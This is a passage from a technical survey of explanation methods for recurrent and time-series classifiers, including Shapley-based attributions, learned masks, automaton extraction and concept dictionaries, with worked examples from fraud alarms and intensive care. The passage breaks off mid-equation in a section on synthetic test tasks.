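Occlusion can also mislead when events interact, whatever window or replacement value is used. Suppose a fraud alarm scores 1 if an account's history contains an enrolment (such as a new device or a changed password), a login and a transaction, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of these events switches the alarm off, so occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to 3 although the alarm's score is only 1. Now suppose that either of two suspicious events is enough to trigger the alarm. If both are present, removing just one leaves the alarm on, so occlusion gives each event 0, even though removing both would switch it off.

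### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a network, they add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each input makes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on them. With $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the formula is

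$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. In the alarm that needs three events, the login changes the output only if the enrolment and the transaction are already present. This happens in $\frac{2!\,0!}{3!} = \frac{1}{3}$ of the orders, so the login gets 1/3, as do the other two events. If either of two events is enough to trigger the alarm, whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

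| The alarm sounds if the history contains | Occlusion, per event | Shapley value, per event |
|---|---|---|
| all three events | 1 | 1/3 |
| either of two events | 0 | 1/2 |
| both of two events | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values add up to the score in every row, but they are the same for "either" and "both". An analyst can tell from the occlusion scores, but not from the Shapley values, whether the alarm would have sounded without one of the events.

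Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions sum to the difference between the network's output and its output when nothing is present, which matches the completeness property of integrated gradients with that output as the baseline. Missingness means that an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, that input's attribution does not fall. The result holds for one fixed definition of $v$, so two researchers who define absence differently can both compute correct Shapley values and get different attributions.

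### LIME and KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of inputs, which means $2^{432}$ runs for the 432 cells of the intensive-care patient. Practical methods therefore try only a sample of combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known of them, LIME, which works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or time windows.
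2. Switch off random subsets of the parts and record the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each altered input $z$.
3. Give each altered input a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, which falls as its distance $D$ from the original grows.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses only a few of the parts, by minimising $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ records which parts are on. Its coefficients are the attributions.

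LIME works with any classifier, but its explanation is only as good as the linear fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be too non-linear for a good fit even close to the input, and suggest reporting the quality of the fit to users. They also note that switching parts of the input on and off cannot explain everything. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro". Similarly, a list of events cannot explain how a recurrent network reacts to their order. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing neighbours at random makes the explanation uncertain.

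The three-event alarm has only eight combinations. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each event a coefficient of 1/4 and has a constant of −1/4. For the actual input, the fit predicts 1/2, although the alarm scored 1.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that avoid this mismatch. For $M$ parts, of which $|z'|$ are on, KernelSHAP uses

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

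The weight is infinite when every part is on or every part is off, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly in both cases. For the alarm, the constant becomes 0 and each event gets 1/3, its Shapley value. With ten parts, a combination with one or nine parts on gets 70 times the weight of a combination with five on. KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values if it tries every combination and approximates them if it tries only a sample.

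### TimeSHAP

If KernelSHAP varies only the latest event in a bank account's history, the hidden state stays fixed and the explanation leaves out all earlier events. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) considered treating the hidden state as one more input, but this would give the earlier events one combined importance score, so they varied the whole sequence instead.

TimeSHAP arranges the sequence as a grid $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event. A second grid $B$ holds each feature's average in the training data. To explain events, the method replaces whole columns:

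$$h(z) = X D_z + B\,(I - D_z)$$

$D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each event that stays and a 0 for each event whose values are replaced by the averages. Putting the diagonal matrix on the left instead of the right switches features on and off across the whole sequence. KernelSHAP then calculates the attributions from the network's outputs.

Long histories make this slow to compute, so TimeSHAP first groups the distant events. Starting at the most recent event, the algorithm cuts the sequence into an older and a newer part and calculates the exact Shapley value of each, which needs only four combinations. It moves the cut back one event at a time until the value of the older part drops below a tolerance, then treats that part as a single event. Because this test uses the older part's total, the algorithm could merge two old events that contributed +0.2 and −0.2 and report almost no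 contribution from either.

Bento and colleagues applied the method to a GRU that detects criminals taking over bank accounts. With a tolerance of 0.025, grouping reduced the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. They allowed 32,000 combinations per explanation, enough to calculate attributions exactly for sequences of up to about 15 events. Only 10% of the original sequences were that short, compared with 58% after grouping. Even so, the attributions varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 0.98 times their mean, down from 1.71 without grouping.

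The last step computes attributions for single cells, each of which is one feature at one event. TimeSHAP keeps a cell separate only if both its event and its feature have large attributions, and it groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, two events and three features matter, so TimeSHAP explains 13 groups instead of 600 cells. If a cell mattered a great deal but its event and feature were otherwise unimportant, TimeSHAP would group it with other cells, and it would get no attribution of its own.

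In the sequences that the GRU flagged, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average and the history for the rest. One flagged account had 286 events and a score of 0.84. An enrolment four events before the end contributed 0.48 and the latest transaction 0.001, so an explanation of the latest event alone would have missed the enrolment. The enrolment started a sequence of enrolment, login and transaction that fraud analysts know from other stolen accounts.

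Later versions such as WindowSHAP and OrdSHAP also give attributions over time. *DynSurvX* (2026) notes that calculating attributions jointly over features and times still takes a lot of computation, which limits how often a hospital could update them as new predictions arrive.

### What "absent" means for a time series

All these methods need a value for $v(S)$, the output when some inputs are absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of it. The single-reference definition replaces absent inputs with fixed values. The marginal definition draws them from other cases, regardless of the inputs that are present, and averages the outputs. The conditional definition averages only over cases that match the inputs that are present.

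The choice between the marginal and conditional definitions matters whenever inputs are related. Suppose a network outputs 1 for low blood pressure and 0 otherwise, and never uses heart rate. In its training data, half the patients have low blood pressure, and exactly those patients have a fast heart rate. Before any input is known, the expected output is 0.5. For a patient with both signs, the marginal definition assigns 0.5 to blood pressure and 0 to heart rate. Under the conditional definition, knowing only that the heart rate is fast raises the expected output to 1, because every patient with a fast heart rate has low blood pressure, so each sign gets 0.25.

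The marginal result describes this network better, but the method had to test patients with both low blood pressure and a slow heart rate, who never occurred in training. The conditional definition avoids such patients but credits a variable that the network doesn't use. Conditional averages are also difficult to estimate. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with them, but their practical shortcuts assume that inputs are independent and, in the simplest version, that the model is linear. TimeSHAP's grid of averages is this simplest version, although neither assumption holds for a GRU that processes related events.

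In a time series, each reading is also related to its neighbours. If a patient's heart rate has been 140 for hours and a method replaces one reading with the average of 80, the input now contains a sudden drop and recovery. The output may change because of this artificial jump, or it may stay the same, even if the reading mattered, because the network can infer the missing value from the hours on either side. Replacing a feature with its average also has no effect if the feature never varies. Bento and colleagues found two features with zero attribution in every sequence, and the raw data showed that neither ever varied.

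*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) tried zeros, averages, random noise and constants from −2 to 2 as replacement values, on signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, to test whether the effect of a replacement depends on the class. The choice of value does not always matter much. In the heartbeat classifiers, zeros and averages led to accuracies that differed by only 1 to 4 percentage points, though attributions for single heartbeats could differ more.

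Researchers can also measure how unusual the altered inputs are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares the distribution of altered sequences with that of the originals, and reports a closer match for its own method than for conventional masking. Realistic inputs remove one source of error but do not guarantee a faithful explanation, as the blood pressure example shows.

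### Learned masks

Instead of testing combinations of inputs, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for a small set of readings that is enough to preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives each reading $x_{t,i}$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the reading with a local average $\mu_{t,i}$ of the same variable:

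$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

A mask value of 1 keeps the reading and a value of 0 replaces it with the average. The average covers the steps before and after the reading, or only earlier steps in a variant for forecasting. Dynamask then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c$$

The first term grows as the prediction for the altered input moves away from the original prediction. The second pushes a chosen fraction $a$ of the mask values towards 1 and the others towards 0. The optional third term penalises differences between consecutive mask values. Dynamask finds the smallest sufficient set by searching for the lowest $a$ that keeps the first term below a threshold.

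In one test of Dynamask, a GRU read artificial sequences in which one of three variables determined the label at each step. Dynamask marked 32% of the readings as important, close to the correct share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%. Dynamask's selection was more precise but included somewhat fewer of the relevant readings.

The local average keeps the altered sequence close to the original, but it limits what Dynamask can detect. If a patient's blood pressure has been low for two days, the average of neighbouring hours is just as low. Replacing the readings changes almost nothing, so Dynamask will tend not to mark them, even if the low pressure determined the prediction. Standard implementations of mask methods also assume dense, regular measurements, whereas hospitals order laboratory tests at irregular intervals, as *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting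 Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes.

### Explaining a change in the prediction

Some networks update their prediction at every step, and a doctor may want to know why the risk has just risen. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed Feature Importance in Time (FIT) for this purpose. Let $p_{t-1}$ be the prediction before the new readings arrive and $p_t$ the prediction after all of them have arrived. Let $p_{t-1,S}$ be the prediction from the earlier data plus only the new readings in $S$. FIT scores these readings as

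$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical. The first term is the total shift, and the second is the part that the readings in $S$ do not explain. Suppose the risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 0.5, blood pressure scores 0.36. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.3, heart rate scores 0.19. A reading that on its own would have lowered the risk gets a negative score.

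To calculate $p_{t-1,S}$, FIT needs plausible values for the new readings outside $S$. A separate recurrent network learns how the measurements change over time and generates these values from the past measurements and the readings in $S$. The altered inputs are more realistic than if a fixed constant were used, but the scores also depend on how well this network has learned the data.

FIT compares each reading only with the prediction at the same step, so it misses delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT. It scores the effect of variable $S$ at step $a$ on a later prediction at step $b$ as a difference:

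$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i(S)_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at $b$ when the values of $S$ from $a$ to $b$ are unknown. Suppose blood pressure falls at hour 10 and the alarm sounds at hour 12. Removing only hour 10 would barely change the prediction, because hours 11 and 12 also show the low pressure. WinIT removes hours 10 to 12, then only hours 11 and 12, and scores hour 10 as the difference between the two changes in the prediction. It averages these scores over a window of later predictions.

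Leung and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences in which a spike changed the label two steps later. They measured how well each method picked out the spike that caused the change in a GRU's prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. WinIT scored 0.996, Dynamask 0.502 and FIT 0.002, although FIT had scored 0.803 when there was no delay. Dynamask's 0.502 is probably too high, because it gives many readings the same value and the calculation interpolates across these ties. On another artificial task, Dynamask's score dropped from 0.278 to 0.038 without interpolation, while the other methods' scores stayed similar. WinIT needed a window of at least three steps to cover the delay, so users need some idea of how long effects can take.

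### Failures in critical care

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to a network that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. The network was a transformer that uses only past and current data, but most of the methods also work on recurrent classifiers. A seven-day stay has 2,016 steps and 231 variables, or 465,696 cells, so switching cells off one at a time is impractical. Yadav and Subbian examined the methods' maps for two patients by eye, so their study shows that the methods can fail but not how often they do.

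Attribution maps from the gradient, SHAP and occlusion methods changed markedly between two consecutive predictions, made five minutes apart during an episode of circulatory failure, although a patient's condition rarely changes much in that time. Such jumps make an explanation less plausible, but they do not prove that it is unfaithful, because a new laboratory result can arrive between predictions and the network may respond strongly to it. The gradient and SHAP maps also concentrated on the current step and were almost empty for the earlier hours, so they gave little indication of what the network had used before the failure began.

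A clearer failure was that maps from occlusion and related methods often attributed a prediction to readings taken after it. This transformer cannot use later readings, so changing them cannot alter the prediction, and the attributions cannot describe how the network made it. The error probably arose because the software combined effects on several predictions into one map.

Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition*, had already adapted TimeSHAP in a way that rules this out. Their GRU predicts each day whether an intensive-care patient has a drug-resistant infection. Their method, IT-SHAP, explains each day's output using only the data up to that day, and a mask handles stays of different lengths. Because it explains every day separately, its attributions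 can still jump from one day to the next.

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks, partly because the maps from Dynamask and a related method changed more smoothly over time. But Dynamask's objective can include a penalty for differences between consecutive mask values, which would tend to make the map smooth even if the network's use of the readings changed abruptly.

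## Explaining the whole classifier

With only local explanations, a bank that wants to know how its fraud detector treats accounts in general would have to read thousands of them and notice what they have in common. A global explanation summarises the detector's general behaviour in a form short enough to read, but it leaves out part of what the network does. If the summary can classify sequences by itself, researchers can measure this loss by counting how often it agrees with the network, without an expert or a ground-truth explanation. High agreement shows that the summary gives similar outputs, though it may reach them in a different way.

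### Extracting an automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another each time it reads a symbol. Suppose a bank codes each payment on an account as 1 if it declined the payment and 0 if it did not, and a recurrent network has learned to raise an alarm when the history contains two 1s in a row. An automaton needs only three states to do the same:

| State | What it stands for | After a 0 | After a 1 | Alarm |
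|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no pair yet, last symbol was not a 1 | A | B | no |
| B | no pair yet, last symbol was a 1 | A | C | no |
| C | the pair has occurred | C | C | yes |

The history 0 1 0 1 1 0 takes the automaton through A, B, A, B, C and C, so the alarm sounds.

The network's hidden-state vector may differ after every history, but *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why it makes sense to group these vectors into states. If two sequences produce the same vector, the network will respond the same way to any further input, so one state can represent both. In practice the vectors are often only similar, and extracting states then relies on the assumption that similar vectors lead to similar responses to further input.

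The older way to group them is clustering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to second-order networks, a design that multiplies the input by the hidden state:

1. Run the network on many sequences and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group these vectors into $K$ clusters.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count which cluster comes next, and keep only the most frequent move.
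4. Merge clusters that behave identically.

The third step can discard moves that the automaton needs. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the clustering puts A and B together. After a 1, the combined cluster sometimes leads back to itself (from A) and sometimes to C (from B). In random histories of 0s and 1s, at least two thirds of these moves lead back. The procedure therefore drops the move to C, and the automaton never raises an alarm. A larger $K$ avoids this, and the fourth step removes any duplicates, but researchers have to choose $K$ without knowing how many states the network needs.

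Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, such as "never three 0s in a row". On long strings, some of the automata were more accurate than the networks they came from. An automaton is a less faithful explanation of its network on the strings where it corrects the network's mistakes, though an engineer may welcome the greater accuracy.

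### Learning from counterexamples

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoids fixing the number of clusters in advance. It uses L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular sequence, and is answered by running the network on it. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every sequence. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a sequence that the two classify differently.

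In the alarm example, L\* first finds that the network raises no alarm for the empty history, for 0 or for 1, so it proposes an automaton with a single state that never raises the alarm. The history 11 is a counterexample, so L\* also checks what happens when another 1 follows each history. Another 1 sets off the alarm after the history 1 but not after the empty history, so these two histories need separate states. The history 11 needs a third state because the alarm is already on. The result is the automaton in the table.

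Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because nobody can test infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher automaton built from regions of the hidden-state space, starting with one region that covers everything. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the algorithm checks them against the network's classification. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rougher one was wrong, the algorithm splits a region in two. The search stops when the two automata classify all sequences the same way.

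This guarantees that every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour, but the automaton may still be missing states. In one of 54 tests on small random languages, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its LSTM poorly.

Weiss and colleagues measured how often the automaton agreed with the network, not with the correct labels. For a GRU that recognised balanced parentheses, the automaton matched the network on 99.98% of the training sequences, compared with 87.12% when L\* used randomly sampled counterexamples. No finite automaton can track unlimited nesting, but each counterexample let this one track one more level, up to eight. Clustering with up to 100 clusters only roughly reproduced three levels. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had made no errors on about 44,600 training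 sequences.

The method failed on an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses. The LSTM had classified all 40,000 training sequences and 2,000 test sequences correctly, but the search soon found that it accepted the invalid address "25.net". After 400 seconds, the method had still not produced a usable automaton. The last complete one had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. A developer would have learned more from the counterexamples than from this automaton. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could have represented the network.

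### Large vocabularies and continuous signals

An automaton needs a move for every combination of state and symbol, so the alarm needs six. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extracts an automaton from an LSTM that sorts news titles by topic. With 20,317 different words and 40 states, this automaton needs more than 800,000 moves. The data contain only 205,927 words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word occurs about twice. A word that occurs twice can provide examples of at most two of its 40 moves.

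They used a weighted automaton, which can be in several states at once with different probabilities. Each word $w$ has a matrix $E_w$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The class scores for a sentence are

$$I \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} E_{w_t}\right) F$$

where the product follows the order of the words, $I$ marks the starting state and $F$ holds the average class probabilities of each state. A word that never occurred in state $i$ leaves row $i$ empty. Wei and colleagues fill it partly with moves from similar states and partly with a probability of staying put.

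In their example, a word led from state 1 to state 1 once and to state 2 three times. From state 2, it led to each of these states once, and it never occurred in state 3. If state 1 is similar enough to state 3 for its counts to be doubled, the borrowed counts are $2 \times (1, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0)$, or probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Giving half the weight to these and half to staying in state 3 makes the third row an informed guess of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5.

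The table shows the share of test sentences to which the automaton and the LSTM assigned the same class. Each of the last two rows adds a step to the method in the row above it.

| Treatment of missing moves | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 26% | 57% |
| All next states equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Add a chance of staying put after every word | 82% | 92% |
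| Also run the LSTM on altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

The guesses evidently work well on average, but two measures of agreement can conflict. For the news titles, adding a chance of staying in the same state raised the automaton's agreement with the LSTM on classes from 80% to 82%, but it also increased the distance between their probabilities from 0.10 to 0.13, where 0 means identical. The larger distance would matter to a bank that ranks accounts by score.

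Wei and colleagues also lose information by forming states from the LSTM's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. A good network for the declined payments would output almost the same low probability in states A and B, so this method would merge them. Each isolated 1 would then shift some weight to C, and enough of them would cause a false alarm.

Measurements have no fixed vocabulary of symbols. A hospital could code each reading as low, normal or high, but the 23 variables in the intensive-care study would then give $3^{23}$, or about 94 billion, possible symbols at each step. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label each move between states with an interval instead of a symbol. The user first divides the range of inputs, for example at a blood pressure of 90. The algorithm then builds a tree from recorded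 runs of the network, widens the intervals to include each new reading, and merges states that have the same output and similar hidden states in the network.

If the network's real threshold is 85, readings of 83 and 87 fall in the same range but lead to different outputs. The user can detect this contradiction in the recorded runs and try smaller ranges. Slimi and colleagues count two kinds of error separately. The automaton may accept a sequence that the network rejects, because merging made it too permissive, or reject one that the network accepts, because there were too few recorded runs.

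On seven toy languages of decimal numbers, their automata had at most four states and agreed completely with the networks. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the numbers, because only the range of each number matters in these languages, mostly whether it is negative. Nobody knows a suitable division for a network trained on hospital records.

### Phrases and state diagrams

For text, a list of telling phrases may be easier to read than an automaton with thousands of moves. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, get such a list from an LSTM by first scoring each word. In the simpler of their two versions, the score of the word at step $t$ for class $k$ is

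$$s_{k,t} = \exp\Big(W_k\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\big)\Big)$$

$W_k$ contains the output layer's weights for the class. The difference in brackets is the change in the cell state when the LSTM reads the word. Multiplying the scores of all words gives $\exp(W_k h_T)$, the class's unnormalised probability. The other version also multiplies earlier cell contents by the later forget gates, so a word that the LSTM has since forgotten gets little credit.

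A phrase's score is the average product of its word scores for one class, divided by the same average for the other class. If "never go back" multiplies the negative class by 3 on average and the positive class by 0.5, it scores 6 as a negative phrase. Murdoch and Szlam sort the phrases by score and use the list as a classifier. A review gets the class of the first phrase on the list that it contains.

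The rules classified 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly and the LSTM 95.3%. For single sentences from film reviews, the figures were 76.2% and 87.3%. These accuracies do not measure faithfulness directly, because they compare each classifier with human labels, but with two classes they limit how often the rules and the LSTM can agree. On the Yelp reviews, agreement could range from 82%, if the two never misclassified the same review, to 91%, if the rules misclassified every review that the LSTM did.

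Accuracy depends heavily on the local scores. When Murdoch and Szlam built the rules from gradients instead, accuracy on Yelp fell to 65.0%. Even with good scores, the rules ignore everything outside the matching phrase. For example, one negative review calls its topic "a great subject for a movie" before complaining that Hollywood squandered it. A rule that counts "is a great" as praise misses the complaint, which an LSTM can take into account.

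*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combines phrases with a state diagram. The system records the hidden states of a GRU on its training texts, reduces their 256 dimensions with principal component analysis and groups the results into 40 states. It colours each state by the class that the network usually predicts there, and draws wider arrows for more frequent transitions. Clicking on a state shows the words that lead to it. In a network for toxic comments, one state was associated with words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the network predicted "toxic" on about 89% of its visits there.

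DeepSeer also lists sequences of states at which the prediction flips and sequences that occur only in misclassified texts. One such list for the toxicity network contained "!!!" and "???", which suggests that the network had learned to rely on punctuation. DeepSeer is meant for debugging, and its developers compared it with LIME in a user study.

On test data, the simplified model gave the same class as the original for 99% of comments in the toxicity dataset, 97% of Quora questions and 85% of news articles. However, 92% of the training comments were harmless. If the test comments were similar, a diagram that never predicted toxicity would agree with the network on roughly nine out of ten. DeepSeer also finds the path of a new text by running the original network and looking up the cluster of each hidden state, so the agreement probably tests the diagram's states more than the arrows between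 them. An extracted automaton has to find the next state without running the network.

### Adding up local explanations

A ranking of variables is easier to produce, but positive and negative attributions can cancel out when researchers average them over many cases. If creatinine adds 0.4 to one patient's predicted risk and subtracts 0.4 from another's, its average attribution is 0, as if the network ignored creatinine. The average of the absolute values is 0.4, which shows that creatinine affected the predictions but not whether it raised or lowered them.

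In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 1,519 ambulance transfers of critically ill children to predict deterioration in the next 15 minutes, and explained them with integrated gradients. Within a single transfer, a vital sign can push the prediction up at one moment and down at the next. Signed sums would have understated its influence, so the team used absolute values.

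In the network for breathing problems, blood pressure from a cuff ranked among the most influential inputs, but the ranking does not show whether high or low pressure raised the predicted risk. Kapur and colleagues recovered part of this information by comparing positive with negative predictions, and found that the positive ones relied more on oxygen saturation. Averaging absolute values also keeps noise from cancelling out. If a useless variable gets attributions of +0.1 and −0.1 at random, its signed average is close to 0, but its absolute average is 0.1. A variable with noisy attributions can therefore rank above one with a small, steady effect.

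Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, kept the signs of the word scores and avoided averaging across cases. Their convolutional network classifies cancer pathology reports and abstains on uncertain cases. For each of two cancer types, they arranged about 13,000 explanations in a table with one row per report and one column per word, then reduced the table with principal component analysis. The first two components captured most of the variation, and reports with similar explanations ended up close together. This helped the researchers separate errors caused by conflicting evidence from errors in the labels, which a single ranking would have hidden. However, they summed the scores for all occurrences of a word in a report, so the table doesn't show the context of each occurrence. Any mistake in the underlying explanation method,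 gradient times input, also carries over to the components.

For signals, adding up attributions hour by hour makes little sense if the same pattern occurs at different times. Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *L2GTX*, therefore describe each signal by its events, which are rises, falls, peaks and dips. L2GTX takes 15 or 30 signals per class and works in five steps:

1. For each signal, make altered copies, count the events of each kind in them, and fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from these counts. The coefficients are the local importance scores.
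2. Merge similar events across signals, such as rises that start at about the same time and last about equally long.
3. Calculate the global importance of each merged event $j$ as $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |M_{i,j}|}$, where $M_{i,j}$ is its importance in signal $i$.
4. Select signals one at a time, always taking the one whose events add the most importance that the selection does not yet cover.
5. Report the average time, length or height of each event in the selected signals, with its spread.

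Suppose an early rise has local scores of 0.50 and 0.31 in the first two of three heartbeats, a peak scores 0.36 in the first only, and a late dip scores 0.25 in the third only. Their global importances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. L2GTX selects the first heartbeat, which covers the rise and the peak, for a total importance of 1.5. It then selects the third, which adds the dip, because the second contains only the rise. The selection formula counts only positive entries, so if the local scores keep their signs, an event that always counts against a class could rank as important without any selected signal covering it.

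Mekonnen and colleagues measure global faithfulness as the average $R^2$ of the local linear models for the selected signals. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the network's output that a linear model reproduces. They tested a convolutional network and one combined with an LSTM. For the combined network, the score ranged from about 0.5 on artificial shapes to 0.83 on heartbeats. The score hardly changed whether L2GTX merged few events or many, so Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that merging preserves faithfulness.

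The score cannot support that conclusion, because L2GTX fits the linear models before it merges events. Merging therefore cannot change any $R^2$, only which signals enter the average. If L2GTX merged all rises into a single event, "the signal rises at some point", and selected the same heartbeats, the score would be identical. A more direct test would use the finished summary to predict the network's class for new signals, as Weiss and colleagues do with automata. The score does show how much the linear models leave unexplained before any merging, which was about half of the combined network's behaviour for the artificial shapes.

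### Learning a dictionary of concepts

A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activations instead. It is a second network that learns to rewrite these activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* adapts the idea to 48-hour records from intensive care. Each of its 1,280 entries has a weight for every variable, most of them zero, and up to four time windows. The strength of a window at hour $t$ is

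$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The window is centred at hour $\mu = 36$ and has a width of $\sigma = 4$ hours, so its strength is 1 at hour 36, 0.61 at hour 40 and 0.14 at hour 44. An entry could combine low blood pressure with a high dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, both around hour 36. A doctor would recognise this combination as shock.

The autoencoder reconstructs the network's internal vector for variable $v$ at hour $t$ as

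$$\hat{H}_{t,v} = \sum_k a_{k,t}\, w_{k,v}\, p_k + b$$

Here $a_{k,t}$ is how active entry $k$ is at that hour within its windows, $w_{k,v}$ is its weight for the variable, and $p_k$ is a direction in the network's internal space. The vector $b$ is the same for all cells. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error relative to the size of the original vector, and the remaining error is information the dictionary has lost.

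A good reconstruction can include patterns that the network represents but does not use for its prediction. A separate selector therefore learns to choose about 64 of the possible windows for each patient. Training rewards the selector for choosing windows that reproduce the network's prediction by themselves and whose removal weakens that prediction.

The researchers then ran a deletion test, in which they replaced the readings that the explanation ranked highest with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable and measured the change in the prediction. Replacing the readings that the dictionary ranked highest had the largest effect on four of five networks. On a hybrid of a transformer and Mamba, the dictionary scored 0.097, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method and 0.002 for random choices. On the fifth network, a transformer called STraTS, it scored 0.016, compared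 with 0.067 for integrated gradients. The researchers attribute this to an averaging step in STraTS that mixes information about different variables.

The selector's training target resembles the deletion test, which gives it an advantage over methods such as integrated gradients. But this advantage does not fully explain the result, because the same selector scored only 0.038 when it worked on raw hidden states without a dictionary.

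The test gives stronger evidence for an entry's variables than for its timing. Removing the sparse variable weights lowered the score by 58% to 75%, while removing the time windows made little difference. The windows mainly make the entries easier to read, so an entry that covers hours 32 to 40 is weak evidence that the network treats those hours as a unit. The test also doesn't check the entries' names, which a language model wrote and clinicians rated as plausible. The dictionary depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the training, matching entries shared about 77% of their variables.

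Four of the five networks were transformers and the fifth was the Mamba hybrid, so none was an LSTM or a GRU. The method requires a separate internal vector for each variable at each hour, but an LSTM that reads all vital signs together has one hidden state per hour that mixes them. A network that reads one measurement at a time would come closer to this, although its hidden state would still carry information from all earlier measurements.

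## The view that methods should be tested where the correct explanation is known

Nobody could check the explanations in the intensive-care study because nobody knew how the network used readings such as creatinine. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing a task in which they know which inputs determine the answer. They then train a network on the task, apply an explanation method and check whether the method attributes the answer to those inputs. Supporters of these tests argue that real networks are harder to explain, so if a method cannot find the two numbers that a tiny network adds together, there is no reason to trust its account of 432 readings from an intensive-care patient.

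### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues included the simplest test of this kind in their 2019 comparison of methods for LSTMs. Every step of a sequence has two entries. Two of the steps carry a number in the first entry, and all the others carry a distracting number in the second:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0\\
0.7 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.6 & 0 & 0.9
\end{pmatrix}
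$$

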